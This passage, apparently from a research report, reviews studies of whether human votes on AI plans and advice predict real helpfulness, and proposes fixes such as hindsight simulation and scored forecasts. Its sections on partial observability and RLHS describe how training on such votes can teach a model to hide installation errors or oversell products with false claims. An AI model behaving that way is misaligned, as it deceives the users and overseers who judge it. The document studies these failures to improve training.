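More recent studies give mixed results. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), people who did a planning task with an interface in which a language model explained the options reported a significantly better experience than people with a basic interface. The objective benefit was less certain. They reached an acceptable plan in fewer rounds, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who used the new interface more performed better, but this could also be because more capable or more motivated people used it more.

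*Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI* (2025) found that, on difficult tasks with tight constraints, people with the AI assistant Copilot performed better, enjoyed the work more and reported less mental effort than people without it. The difference between having an assistant and having none is probably much larger, and easier to notice, than the difference between two reasonable plans.

Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, also found that people gave higher ratings to the help that worked better. They asked 114 people to watch 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and click on any that became critical. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds. One voice assistant described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other gave shorter alerts when it expected listeners to fill in the rest from an earlier briefing, which left time to mention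 more problems. People with the second assistant detected more problems, did so sooner, and more often rated the assistant as helpful.

Votes may predict help better when the judge can see or feel the benefit. In the drone study, people gave a rating after every scene, when they had just heard the alerts and acted on them, whereas a person who reads two plans has only the text to go on. The maths votes fit this explanation, since the length of a plan is visible on the page. So do Planorama's attention checks, in which nearly all users rejected a plan that was clearly wrong. By contrast, the students in Bastani and colleagues' study did not notice the harm that showed up in a later test. However, these studies differ in many other ways, and none deliberately varied how visible the benefit was.

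People may also knowingly prefer something that is less likely to succeed. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026), participants decided whether a person or an AI system should do a task. Their choices depended on how accurate each was likely to be and how much the person enjoyed the work. It took about 35 points of enjoyment to offset a 10-point change in relative accuracy. So choosing the less accurate worker was not necessarily a mistake.

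This matters less for the Planorama votes, where voters judged which plan would help the user answer more accurately and quickly, than for products that simply ask which response the user prefers. Developers who want to measure help should ask which response helps more, although the Planorama result shows that a well-worded question is not enough.

Asking voters to explain their choices may not reveal their motives either. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of email-writing situations and asked them to choose the one in which they would rather have AI write a draft. Afterwards, they ranked urgency as the most important factor on average. But across their 750 choices, urgency barely correlated with preference, and the effort of writing the email mattered most. A rule based on the stated reasons predicted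 57.7% of the choices, compared with 58.9% when all four factors had equal weight and 61.3% when the weights came from the choices. These differences are small, and the study did not measure whether AI help improved the emails. Still, a developer should not assume that a voter's explanation accurately describes what decided the vote.

### How far the result applies

The Planorama result comes from short maths and trivia questions with known answers, and the researchers checked the plans' quality by hand. Ordinary training data may contain more pairs in which one plan is obviously bad, and votes on those pairs would probably be more accurate. Longer tasks, such as planning a house move, may involve more problems that a reader cannot foresee, but the researchers did not test this.

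The voters also had little reason to think hard, because their votes affected neither the plan they received nor their chance of a prize. Annotators who are paid the same whichever plan they choose have similarly little incentive. A user about to rely on the chosen plan has more to lose and might judge more carefully.

Newer models could change the result in either direction. If they make fewer outright errors, the remaining differences may be in how easily people can carry out the steps, which could be even harder to judge by reading. But if both plans are good enough for almost everyone, a wrong vote will do little harm. *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, collected votes on the work of newer models. It found no sign that users regretted the actions they had chosen for a research assistant, but it did not measure an objective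 outcome, so it does not repeat the test.

Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that more domains are needed to show whether the mismatch is general. The earlier evidence they cite comes from programming and memory aids for learning vocabulary. A developer who wants to know whether votes predict help in a particular product can run the test of individual choices on its own users. At a success rate of 85%, detecting a 5-point advantage for the preferred plan would take about 1,600 executions, half with the preferred plan and half with the other. The developer can spread these over hundreds of pairs, because no single pair needs its own label. At a dollar per execution, the test would cost about $1,600.

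## Why judges pick the wrong plan, and how to change the comparison

### Surface cues

Votes on untried plans depend partly on surface cues, which are visible features, such as brevity, that sway votes whether or not they affect success. Balepur and colleagues measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the average number of words per step, the overlap between the plan's words and the question's, the variety of its words (different words divided by total words) and a standard readability score. They then used linear regression to test how well differences in these features between two plans predicted the gap in votes and the gap in how much the plans helped.

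The table shows which kind of plan did better on each feature, where the link was statistically significant.

| Feature | More votes, maths | More votes, trivia | More help, maths | More help, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | fewer | fewer | no clear link | fewer |
| Words per step | fewer | fewer | no clear link | fewer |
| Overlap with the question | no clear link | more | no clear link | no clear link |
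| Variety of words | less | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link |
| Readability | no clear link | no clear link | no clear link | lower |
| Adjusted R² | 0.12 | 0.14 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

Adjusted R² is the share of the variation that the features explain, minus an allowance for what the same number of random features would explain by chance. With 150 maths pairs, five random features would on average explain about 3% of the variation in help. The five real features explained about 2%, so the adjusted figure is negative.

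In maths, each extra step cut a plan's lead in the vote by about 12 percentage points, enough to turn an even split into 44 to 56, but made no detectable difference to how much the plan helped. In trivia, voters' preference for shorter plans was partly justified, because plans with fewer and shorter steps also helped more. Plans that were harder to read also helped slightly more. Balepur and colleagues suggest this is probably because they were more specific.

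Noise in the outcome data makes votes and help look more different than they are. With seven users per plan and a success rate of about 85%, the gap between two plans' observed success rates varies by chance with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. If the true gaps were typically about 10 points, even a perfect predictor would explain only about a fifth of the variation in observed gaps. Adjusting for skill and time raises that limit, but noise could still have hidden some real links between these features and help.

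The features also leave most of the variation in votes unexplained. Some of this is chance, since each pair had only about ten votes, but voters may also be reacting to things a word count does not capture.

### Two pairs that voters got wrong

To look for other causes, Balepur and colleagues read all 129 pairs in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. One question asked for the country where the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a New Zealand cricket team, originated. Most users voted for a plan with a single search for the answer. When one user tried it, the search tool returned an unhelpful page about Super Smash. The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who used it answered correctly.

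Voters could not have told from the text how the search engine would handle a compound question. This pair is weak evidence, though, because each trivia plan had only seven or eight users, so one unlucky search changes a plan's success rate by more than 10 points.

The second case is a sum. A basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games. In each game she makes 4 free throws, worth one point each, and 5 two-pointers. How many three-pointers does she average per game? Users could start with the totals or with a single game:

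- Totals first: 345 − 60 − 150 = 135 points from three-pointers; 135 / 3 = 45 three-pointers; 45 / 15 = 3 per game.
- One game first: 345 / 15 = 23 points per game; 23 − 4 − 10 = 9 points from three-pointers; 9 / 3 = 3 per game.

Most users voted for the plan that starts with the totals, but only 30% of those who used it got the right answer, compared with 100% of those who used the other plan. If ten people tried each plan, luck alone would produce a gap this large about three times in a thousand. Balepur and colleagues think voters chose the familiar method, because people often learn to add before dividing.

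A simpler explanation for the failures may be that the totals plan left out a step. Balepur and colleagues describe the plan as finding all the points from three-pointers and dividing by the number of games. That gives 135 / 15 = 9, which is the number of points per game, not shots. They reach 3 only because they give 345 − 60 − 150 as 45 instead of 135. If the plan itself also left out the division by 3, its users failed because of that omission, and the voters overlooked it.

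Wording misled voters in other pairs. For a question about film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, one plan asked for his "major films" and a similar plan asked for his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but five of them searched for that phrase and ended up on the page for *John Carter*. In a maths pair, every voter chose a neatly structured plan that led to a wrong answer over a correct plan that ended with a seemingly redundant instruction to round the answer.

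These explanations are plausible, but Balepur and colleagues already knew which plan was labelled better when they looked for them. They did not report a similar check of the pairs where voters agreed with the label, and familiar methods and appealing phrases may be just as common there. Some of the 129 labels must also be wrong. Voters were right in about 41 of these pairs if 75% of all labels are right and the majority picks the truly better plan 58% of the time, which is consistent with the observed agreement.

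### Correct steps, wrong answers

Balepur and colleagues also reviewed 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, some by users and some by GPT-4o working as an agent with the same kinds of tools. They attributed each failure to a wrong step, an unclear step, a correct step carried out badly, a skipped step, or a copying mistake. For both users and GPT-4o, most failures came from carrying out correct steps badly.

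Some plans did contain wrong steps. For a question about the average number of branches per foot across several trees, the plan divided the average number of branches by the average height. As with the popcorn bags, this gives a different number from the average of the separate ratios. But the researchers had checked the plans by hand before the study, so wrong steps were probably rarer than in unchecked output from the same models.

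The categories depend on some guesswork, because the reviewers had to infer each cause from calculator entries, searches and intermediate answers. One user left every intermediate answer blank and did the sums mentally, so the reviewers could not tell where the error happened. The plan can also be partly at fault for a badly executed step if it asks for a long calculation where a short one would do.

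A judge who checks only whether each step is correct would therefore approve most of these plans. It is more useful to ask where a person following the plan is likely to make a mistake.

### Judges who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a model learns from RLHF when judges cannot see everything that matters. In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. When no error appears, the user does not know whether the assistant left the system untouched or hid a failed installation. If the user assumes that nothing failed, training teaches the assistant to hide errors.

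In their model, the judge forms a belief about what really happened and estimates the value of each option from that belief. The votes follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with the judge's estimates in place of the true values. Training on such votes therefore rewards apparent value:

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate

The overestimate is how far the judge's estimate exceeds a plan's true value, and the underestimate is how far it falls short, so at least one is zero for any plan. Suppose training finds the model with the highest apparent value, but this model is truly worse than the best one available. Its apparent value can match or exceed the best model's only if judges overestimate it more, or underestimate it less, than the best model.

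Lang and colleagues call these two outcomes deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the model looks better because judges overestimate it more. In overjustification, the model loses real value by doing things that make judges underestimate it less. They prove that at least one must occur whenever RLHF settles on a model worse than the best available, provided the same events always look the same to the judge. "Deceptive" describes the effect on the judge and does not require intent.

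A judge can read the whole plan but can't see what will happen when somebody follows it. In the following invented figures, a plan's value is the percentage of users who succeed.

| Plans compared | Users who succeed | Success judges expect | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation: plan B | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Inflation: plan A | 60% | 85% | 25 | 0 |
| Overjustification: plan B, as written | 80% | 70% | 0 | 10 |
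| Overjustification: plan B with a long explanation | 76% | 76% | 0 | 0 |

In the first comparison, judges assess plan B correctly but miss the rounding problem in plan A. Training on their votes raises expected success from 80% to 85%, while real success falls from 80% to 60%. In the second comparison, other judges doubt the short version of plan B. A long explanation of why the percentages should be averaged reassures them but distracts some users, so expected success rises by 6 points while real success falls by 4. Developers who add explanations because judges ask for them should check whether the explanations help users succeed.

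The theory assumes that judges' votes are noisy but otherwise rational given their beliefs, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is optimistic. Plan judges may also fail to use information in front of them, such as the decimal in plan A, which they could find by doing the division.

The theory also suggests two remedies. The first is to tell judges how often people succeed with similar plans. Judges who knew exactly how the model behaves and reasoned perfectly from that would vote correctly on average, even if they saw nothing of a particular case. That is unrealistic, but success rates could bring judges closer to it. The second is to correct for judges' beliefs when learning the reward. Lang and colleagues show that if the developer knows those beliefs, this sometimes recovers the true values up to a constant, but in other cases leaves an ambiguity that more votes can't remove. For plans,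 the developer would first have to measure the beliefs, for example by asking judges to forecast success rates and comparing the forecasts with results.

### Wording the question

No study has yet shown that any of the changes below makes votes on plans predict results better. Planorama asked judges about success and deliberately varied the pairs of plans, but had no comparison group for either change. The evidence on rewording questions, training judges and showing them more comes from a simple driving game. For plans, controlling for length and style, trying a step first and paying for accurate forecasts are only proposals.

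Planorama asked judges about success, but their votes were still not a good guide to which plans helped people. Nobody knows whether asking "Which plan do you prefer?" would have produced worse votes.

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of wording. They taught people the scoring rules of a game in which a van drives around a grid, then asked them to choose between pairs of short paths. People could judge a path by the points collected along it or by the quality of the driving decisions, which also depends on where the van ends up. A van that collects a coin while driving away from its destination does well on points but badly on decision quality. The researchers tried to get people to use each standard and counted how often their choices agreed with it.

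| Change | People per group | Agreement with points so far | Agreement with quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |
| Showing the relevant figures | about 40 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training in one game, judging in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |

Each cell gives the control group's figure first, then the figure for the group that had the change. Asking people which path had "better immediate outcomes", instead of which they preferred, shifted their choices towards paths with more points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect.

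Rewording the question can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random jumps, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people consider the expected final score. It had no significant effect on whether they did, but by one measure it significantly shifted their choices towards the quality of decisions. Developers should test a new question before using it widely.

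A more ambitious change is to have judges forecast how well each plan will work instead of choosing between plans: "Out of 100 people like those who will use this plan, how many will get the right answer on the first try?" Judges can also estimate how long those people will take. This separates accuracy from speed, which the Planorama question combined, and gives the developer numbers to compare with results. It also distinguishes a judge who expects both popcorn plans to work for 80 people from one who expects both to work for 40. If asked to choose between the plans, both judges would mark a tie.

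### Showing judges more, and training them

Showing people the relevant scores had a large effect in the driving game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each path's score under one of the two standards, without telling people to use it. Agreement with the displayed standard rose to about 75%, whichever one was shown, but people still chose against the score about a quarter of the time.

This method needs the true scores, which developers do not normally have. A developer who already knew every plan's success rate would not need votes. But information that is easier to get may help too. Developers could show judges of the Auckland Aces plans what each search returns, and show judges of the popcorn plans the unrounded answer.

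Training is more practical because judges can learn from a few examples and apply the lesson elsewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate one of the scores, using a worked example and practice pairs with feedback. Agreement rose by 22 percentage points for the "points so far" score and by 7 for the quality of decisions, where the control group already agreed more often. The researchers also changed the final question to match the score they had taught, so the gain cannot be credited to training alone.

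People who had learnt to count points also applied the rule in a new game, but those who had learnt the harder standard did not. The harder-standard group also reported more difficulty focusing, averaging 2.4 on a seven-point scale against 1.2 for the points group. People without training needed about half as long, so the researchers paid $3.75 for the question study and $7.50 for the training study.

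Each group had only nine or ten people, and the significance tests on agreement counted each person's roughly 50 choices separately. Choices by the same person tend to be alike, so the results are less certain than if each choice had come from a different person. The researchers also removed people who did not understand the game. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group that learnt to judge decisions, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

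The larger problem for plan judges is that these experiments measured whether people followed a rule that the researchers knew was right for the game. People who learnt to count points mostly followed the rule, though they said they agreed with it only moderately (4.2 out of 7). Training could just as easily teach judges to prefer short plans.

Balepur and colleagues propose teaching users to avoid shallow biases but have not tested this. A developer could try it by showing judges pairs of plans with known results, asking for a forecast, and then revealing the success rates. The practice pairs need reliable results, and labels based on seven users per plan would often be wrong. Twenty pairs with a true gap of 20 points would need about 80 users per plan, or 3,200 executions in total. At a dollar per execution, this would cost $3,200, and every new judge could practise on the same pairs.

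Judges' explanations are a weak basis for deciding what to teach, especially when they are given afterwards. Lai and colleagues found that people mentioned urgency in 20% of the reasons they gave with each choice but in 66% of their later reflections, although it barely affected their choices. Developers who ask for reasons should collect them with each vote, and use a regression like the one for Planorama to check which features affect the votes. Written critiques by another person or a model may also help judges notice flaws.

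### Controlling for length and style

Developers can also leave the judges alone and remove the effect of length from the scores. One way is to add a length term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

log-odds of a vote for A = r_A − r_B + λ × (steps in A − steps in B)

Training estimates λ along with the scores, and the developer then uses only the scores. The Planorama result for maths, where one extra step turns an even split into 44 to 56, corresponds to a λ of about −0.24. In the invented popcorn example, plan A has three steps and plan B has four, so this correction reduces A's lead from 0.85 to 0.61. Plan A would still win about 65% of the votes. The correction does not reveal the rounding problem, and the judges may prefer plan A for reasons other than its length, such as its single division.

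The correction can also remove useful information. On the trivia questions, shorter plans did help more, so subtracting the full effect of length would make the scores worse. A developer can avoid this by having people carry out a sample of the plans, estimating how length affects success, and removing only the part of the voters' length preference that the results do not support.

Alternatively, the developer can give the plans the same layout and a similar number of steps before anyone votes. But rewriting a plan may change how well it works. Merging two steps, for example, could lead users to mistake two calculations for one, as some Planorama users did. Users should therefore receive the version the judges saw.

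### Choosing pairs that differ in substance

The Planorama plans differed in length as well as strategy, so a voter could choose between them by length without considering the strategy. If the plans in each pair used different strategies but had the same number of steps, voters would have to choose on some basis other than length.

In Xing's formula, a vote depends on a default habit plus attention times the real difference in value. An attention of 0.5 and a default of 1.34 in favour of plan A fit the popcorn votes, though other combinations do too. With these values, plan B would have to work for about 96% of users, against 60% for plan A, before the votes split evenly. Plan B now works for 80% of users, and it would win 62% of the votes if matching the plans' appearance removed the default completely. If the judges' attention is zero, however, matching appearance would only produce an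 even split.

Results from the driving game show that the quality of a learnt reward also depends on which pairs people compare, even when they vote well. People who had learnt to count points followed the rule well, but the rewards learnt from their votes, under the matching assumption, often led to poor driving. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that their randomly chosen pairs included too few in which only one van reached its destination early. When they added 50 such pairs, labelled by computer from the true scores, the learnt rewards led to near-optimal driving more often.

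A developer could include pairs of plans that test particular weaknesses, such as a plan with one search against a plan with two, or a plan with a final rounding step against the same plan without it. But a training set with only large, obvious differences would be misleading too, because a model's plans become more alike in quality as it improves, and the reward model must still rank them.

### Having judges try one step first

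Judges could also carry out one step of each plan before voting. This takes much less time than following both plans to the end, and may reveal problems that reading the plans does not. For example, a judge who runs the single search for the Auckland Aces question immediately sees that it returns a useless page.

Whether a judge notices a plan's flaw depends on which step they try. The first step of popcorn plan A is to add 60, 42 and 82, which is easy and might make the plan look even better. The problem appears only in the last step, where the division gives a decimal. If each judge tried one of the three steps at random, only about a third would see it. The developer could instead choose the step where the plans differ most, or the one that looks most likely to fail, and give judges the results of the earlier steps.

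Judges should try a step from each plan, since trying only one could make it seem more familiar or more laborious. They need to do this before seeing the answer, or they will know too much to judge how a new user would cope.

A developer can test this idea by randomly assigning some judges to only read the plans and others to also try a step, using pairs that already have reliable outcome labels. Detecting an improvement from 55% to 65% correct votes would take about 370 votes in each group if the votes were independent. Votes on the same pair are correlated, so the developer should use many pairs and collect somewhat more votes.

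### Paying for honest forecasts

Paying judges for accuracy would give them a reason to think hard, which the Planorama voters lacked. But a badly designed bonus encourages judges to exaggerate.

Wen and colleagues asked judges whether computer programs were correct and how confident they were. A correct judgement earned $9 with 100% confidence and $4 with 75%. An answer of 50% earned $2, while a wrong judgement earned $2 with 75% confidence and $1 with 100%. A judge who is 60% sure can therefore expect:

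- $5.80 by claiming certainty (0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1)
- $3.20 by claiming 75% (0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $2)
- $2 by claiming 50%.

Judges can expect to earn the most by claiming certainty, even when they are only guessing, in which case they can expect $5. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged answers of 50%, and they warn that the confidence figures are not true probabilities. Their scheme rewards judges for being right, but the developer can't reliably use it to tell a confident judge from an unsure one.

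A quadratic score solves this problem. Suppose a judge forecasts the chance q that a randomly chosen user will succeed with a plan. One user then tries it, and the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The judge receives

$5 × (1 − (result − q)²)

If the judge really believes the chance is p, the expected value of the squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The judge controls only the first term on the right, which is zero when q equals p, so an honest answer gives the highest expected payment. A judge who believes the chance is 60% can expect $3.80 by saying 60%, $3.75 by saying 50%, $3.69 by saying 75% and $3.00 by saying 100%.

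The developer can test a random sample of plans, for example 5%, and base payment on those forecasts alone. Honest forecasts still earn judges the most, because they cannot know which plans will be tested. The sample has to be random because if the developer tested only the plans with high forecasts, a judge could avoid a test by giving a low one. One user per tested plan is enough, since the payment depends on the chance that one user succeeds and does not require a firm verdict on the plan. For 10,000 forecasts, this means 500 executions, or about $500 at a dollar each, plus the judges' pay.

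An honest forecast can still be wrong, so the payment must also make it worthwhile for judges to look for problems. Suppose a judge expects plan A to work for 85% of users, but would lower this to the true 60% after doing the division. The better forecast reduces the expected squared error by 0.25², or 0.0625. If the division takes 20 seconds and the judge's time is worth $20 an hour, the effort costs 11 cents. To cover this, the maximum payment must be at least $1.80 per forecast, or $36 per tested forecast if only 5% are tested. Such large, rare payments may lead cautious judges to move their forecasts towards 50%, where the payment is the same whatever happens.

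With a maximum payment of $1.80, an honest forecast of 60% earns about $1.37 on average, which is more than the dollar it costs to have someone carry out the plan once. The developer can reduce the average payment by subtracting a fixed amount from every payment, which does not change the judge's best forecast. Payments can then be totalled over many forecasts so that no judge owes money. Otherwise, scored forecasts are worth buying only if a careful judge's estimate is more informative than one user's success or failure.

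## Asking for the judgement after the outcome

### Predictions that the advice can inflate

Even a judge paid for honest forecasts has to predict what will happen when somebody follows a plan. Much of what the judge knows comes from the plan, so the plan's wording can raise the forecast without raising the chance of success. Suppose the model adds the sentence "This method always gives the exact answer" to popcorn plan A. Judges who expected 85% of users to succeed might now expect 95%, while the real figure stays at 60%. Training on their votes would teach the model to add such sentences.

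A judge who has seen the result no longer has to predict it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, express the difference as two values of the same piece of advice:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from P(s | w)

The state of the world is s, and z is the person's state of mind after reading the advice. EU(s, z) is the benefit the person can expect if the world is in state s and they act on z. The formulas differ only in where s comes from. In the foresight value, s comes from the person's beliefs, b, which the advice has shaped. In the hindsight value, s comes from P, the predictions of a separate simulator whose internal state, w, need not depend on the advice.

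For example, a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. A chatbot claims that one does. A suitable purchase scores 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. If the claim leaves the customer 95% sure that the television has 8K, the foresight value of buying it is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The simulator looks up the television in the product table and finds that it lacks 8K, so the hindsight value is −1. An honest reply leads the customer to buy nothing, which scores 0 either way. The false claim therefore scores higher than the honest reply in foresight but lower in hindsight.

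Overselling does not raise the hindsight value because the simulator never receives the promotional claims. The advice can still raise that value by changing what the person does. Adding "round your answer to a whole number" to plan A would improve the result, but praising the method would not. When the advice is a plan, a simulated user must read it, but the calculator, search tool and answer key must work the same way regardless of the claims in it.

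Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator's mistakes are acceptable as long as they don't depend on the advice. Such mistakes don't reward overselling, but they can still distort training. If the simulator accepted 81.78 as a correct answer, plan A would look better than it is, and the model would learn to write more plans like it.

The judge must also see far enough ahead. If benefits lose value by a factor γ at each step into the future, a judge who sees only N steps can misjudge the difference between two options by at most

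γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest benefits possible in one step. With γ = 0.9 and a range of 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. A popcorn plan has done its work within three minutes, so a short view is enough to see whether the answer is right. Whether the user can answer the next question alone shows up only later.

### Training on simulated outcomes

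Liang and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. In their main experiment, an online shop's chatbot advises a customer who has one essential requirement. The training works as follows:

1. The customer asks about three products. The chatbot can see a table of their features, but the customer cannot.
2. The customer buys one of the products or nothing.
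3. The simulator reveals whether the purchase meets the requirement.
4. The customer, who has visited two shops with different chatbots, chooses the one with the better service.
5. The developer trains the chatbot on these choices, with a reward model or with direct preference optimisation.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices made without step 3, as in ordinary RLHF. They measured true utility on the scale from the television example, except that the score for a suitable purchase was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Overpaying therefore lowered the score.

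With a reward model and immediate judgements, the chatbot's average rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71, which is worse than if customers had bought nothing. With hindsight judgements, the rating was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18, only a little better than buying nothing. Experiments with restaurant and course recommendations showed a similar pattern. When the small model being trained served as its own simulator, true utility was 0.12, which supports the claim that a rough simulator can help.

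The researchers then tested two of the chatbots on 200 people, assigning 10 people to each chatbot in each of 10 shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learnt whether the product met the requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Ordinary RLHF | Trained with hindsight |
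|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The chatbots received similar immediate ratings, although one led to much worse purchases. Immediate ratings were related to true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot (p = 0.0005), but not detectably for the ordinary one (p = 0.47). Immediate ratings may therefore be informative when the advice is honest, but not once training has taught the model to oversell.

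The study shows that people were better off with the hindsight-trained chatbot, but it does not show that people's own hindsight ratings make good training data. In the main training runs, Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, played the customer, the judge and the simulator, and the chatbots were small models from 2023 and 2024. In a separate check, the simulated judge agreed with the majority of human participants on all 10 scenarios, but 10 scenarios are too few to settle how well models can replace people. Participants had no money at stake, and none of the tasks involved following a plan with several steps.

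### Results the judge never sees

Step 3 reveals only whether the chosen product is suitable. Liang and colleagues call this partial hindsight, and they report a case where it failed. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot described one for $950 and left out a $770 one that also had them. The customer bought the first, and hindsight confirmed that its racks were adjustable. The purchase scored 770/950, or 0.81, on the study's measure, but the customer saw nothing that revealed the 19% loss. Oracle hindsight, which shows the judge everything about all the products, would have revealed it.

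People who follow plans are usually in the customer's position. A user answering the popcorn question who writes down 81.78 may never learn that the answer key lists 82, and one who reaches 82 in 70 seconds doesn't know whether the other plan would have taken 40 seconds.

Feedback on real conversations suggests that it matters whether people recognise a bad result. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of the assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which Claude made value judgements or personal decisions for them, for example by scripting a message to a partner. These conversations received more positive ratings than average.

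Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, but still above average when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. People can mark down advice if they regret sending a message, but they have no reason to mark down a false claim they still believe.

The low ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because Sharma and colleagues often used regret as one of the signs to identify those conversations. Users who chose to give ratings may also differ from those who didn't, and no one knows how the raters would have rated different advice.

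### Luck and skill

In the shopping experiment, the product table determined whether a purchase was suitable. A plan's result also depends on luck and on who follows it.

Popcorn plan A succeeds for 60% of users and plan B for 80%. If one user tries each plan, the chance that only B's user succeeds is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%, and the chance that only A's user succeeds is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%. In the other 56% of cases, both succeed or both fail, so the judge can't tell from the outcomes which plan is better.

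| Users per plan | Plan B ahead | Tie | Plan A ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 56% | 12% |
| 10 | 78% | 12% | 11% |

The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding. When one plan comes out ahead, the verdict is right 73% of the time with one user per plan and 88% with ten.

Differences in skill can make a single comparison favour the worse plan. In the invented figures, skilled users succeed 90% of the time with plan A, the worse plan, and less skilled users succeed 65% of the time with plan B. If a skilled user tries A and a less skilled user tries B, only A's user succeeds in about 32% of cases and only B's in about 7%, so A wins almost five times as often as B.

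Adding users averages out luck, but differences in skill average out only if users get their plans at random.

Judges should also record the result separately from their opinion of the plan. Users might blame a good plan after entering a wrong number into the calculator, or praise a bad one after guessing the right answer. The developer can first ask whether the answer was correct, and then which step caused trouble. The second reply helps explain the result but should not replace it.

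### What would have happened without help

A user who succeeds with a plan does not know whether they would have succeeded without it. A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows that experienced users do not reliably know this either. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) asked 16 developers to list real tasks from software projects they knew well. They then randomly decided, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

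The developers predicted that having AI available would cut task times by 24%. After the study, they thought it had cut them by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had worked both with and without AI, but never on the same task, so they had no direct comparison to correct their impression.

The trial had few participants, and developers reported their own working times. The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The participants also knew their projects unusually well, with five years of experience on average, which left less for the AI to add. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI reduced the time spent on one complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. METR's result is strong evidence against trusting people's estimates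 of their own speed, but it is not evidence that AI slows developers down in general.

It is also out of date as a measure of speed. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the first study took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks developers in early 2026 probably gain more from AI than those in early 2025 did, but calls the new data only very weak evidence of how much more.

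The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If AI halves the time for some tasks and makes no difference to others, and developers withhold the first kind, a trial will find no benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, estimates a speedup of 20% under assumptions chosen to give a high estimate, compared with about 6% in METR's overall data.

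METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may also have discouraged participants. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's proposed remedies include shorter experiments, higher pay and fixed tasks. These suit tests of plans, because people are more likely to accept three minutes without a plan than a day of programming without AI. The developer should choose the questions and count abandoned ones as failures in every group, including the one without a plan.

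Asking people directly about the missing comparison is easier but less reliable. In its May survey on how much speed and value people gain from AI, METR (2026) warns that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

The same gap appears in personal advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. A product team that counted only how many people followed the advice would have called it a success. However, everyone talked to a chatbot, so the study can't show whether the advice was better than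 no conversation.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes a study with both comparisons. The researchers randomly assigned 1,400 US adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers collected ratings along the way and compared surveys from before and after. The group without AI shows what would have happened anyway, and the neutral group helps separate the effect of flattery from that of having 12 conversations.

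Ratings given during use can also miss that a benefit later fades. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt about 2.5 percentage points more positive while talking to an AI that sought a relationship with them than while talking to one that avoided it. The benefit shrank over repeated conversations, and the relationship-seeking AI did not improve their psychological and social health.

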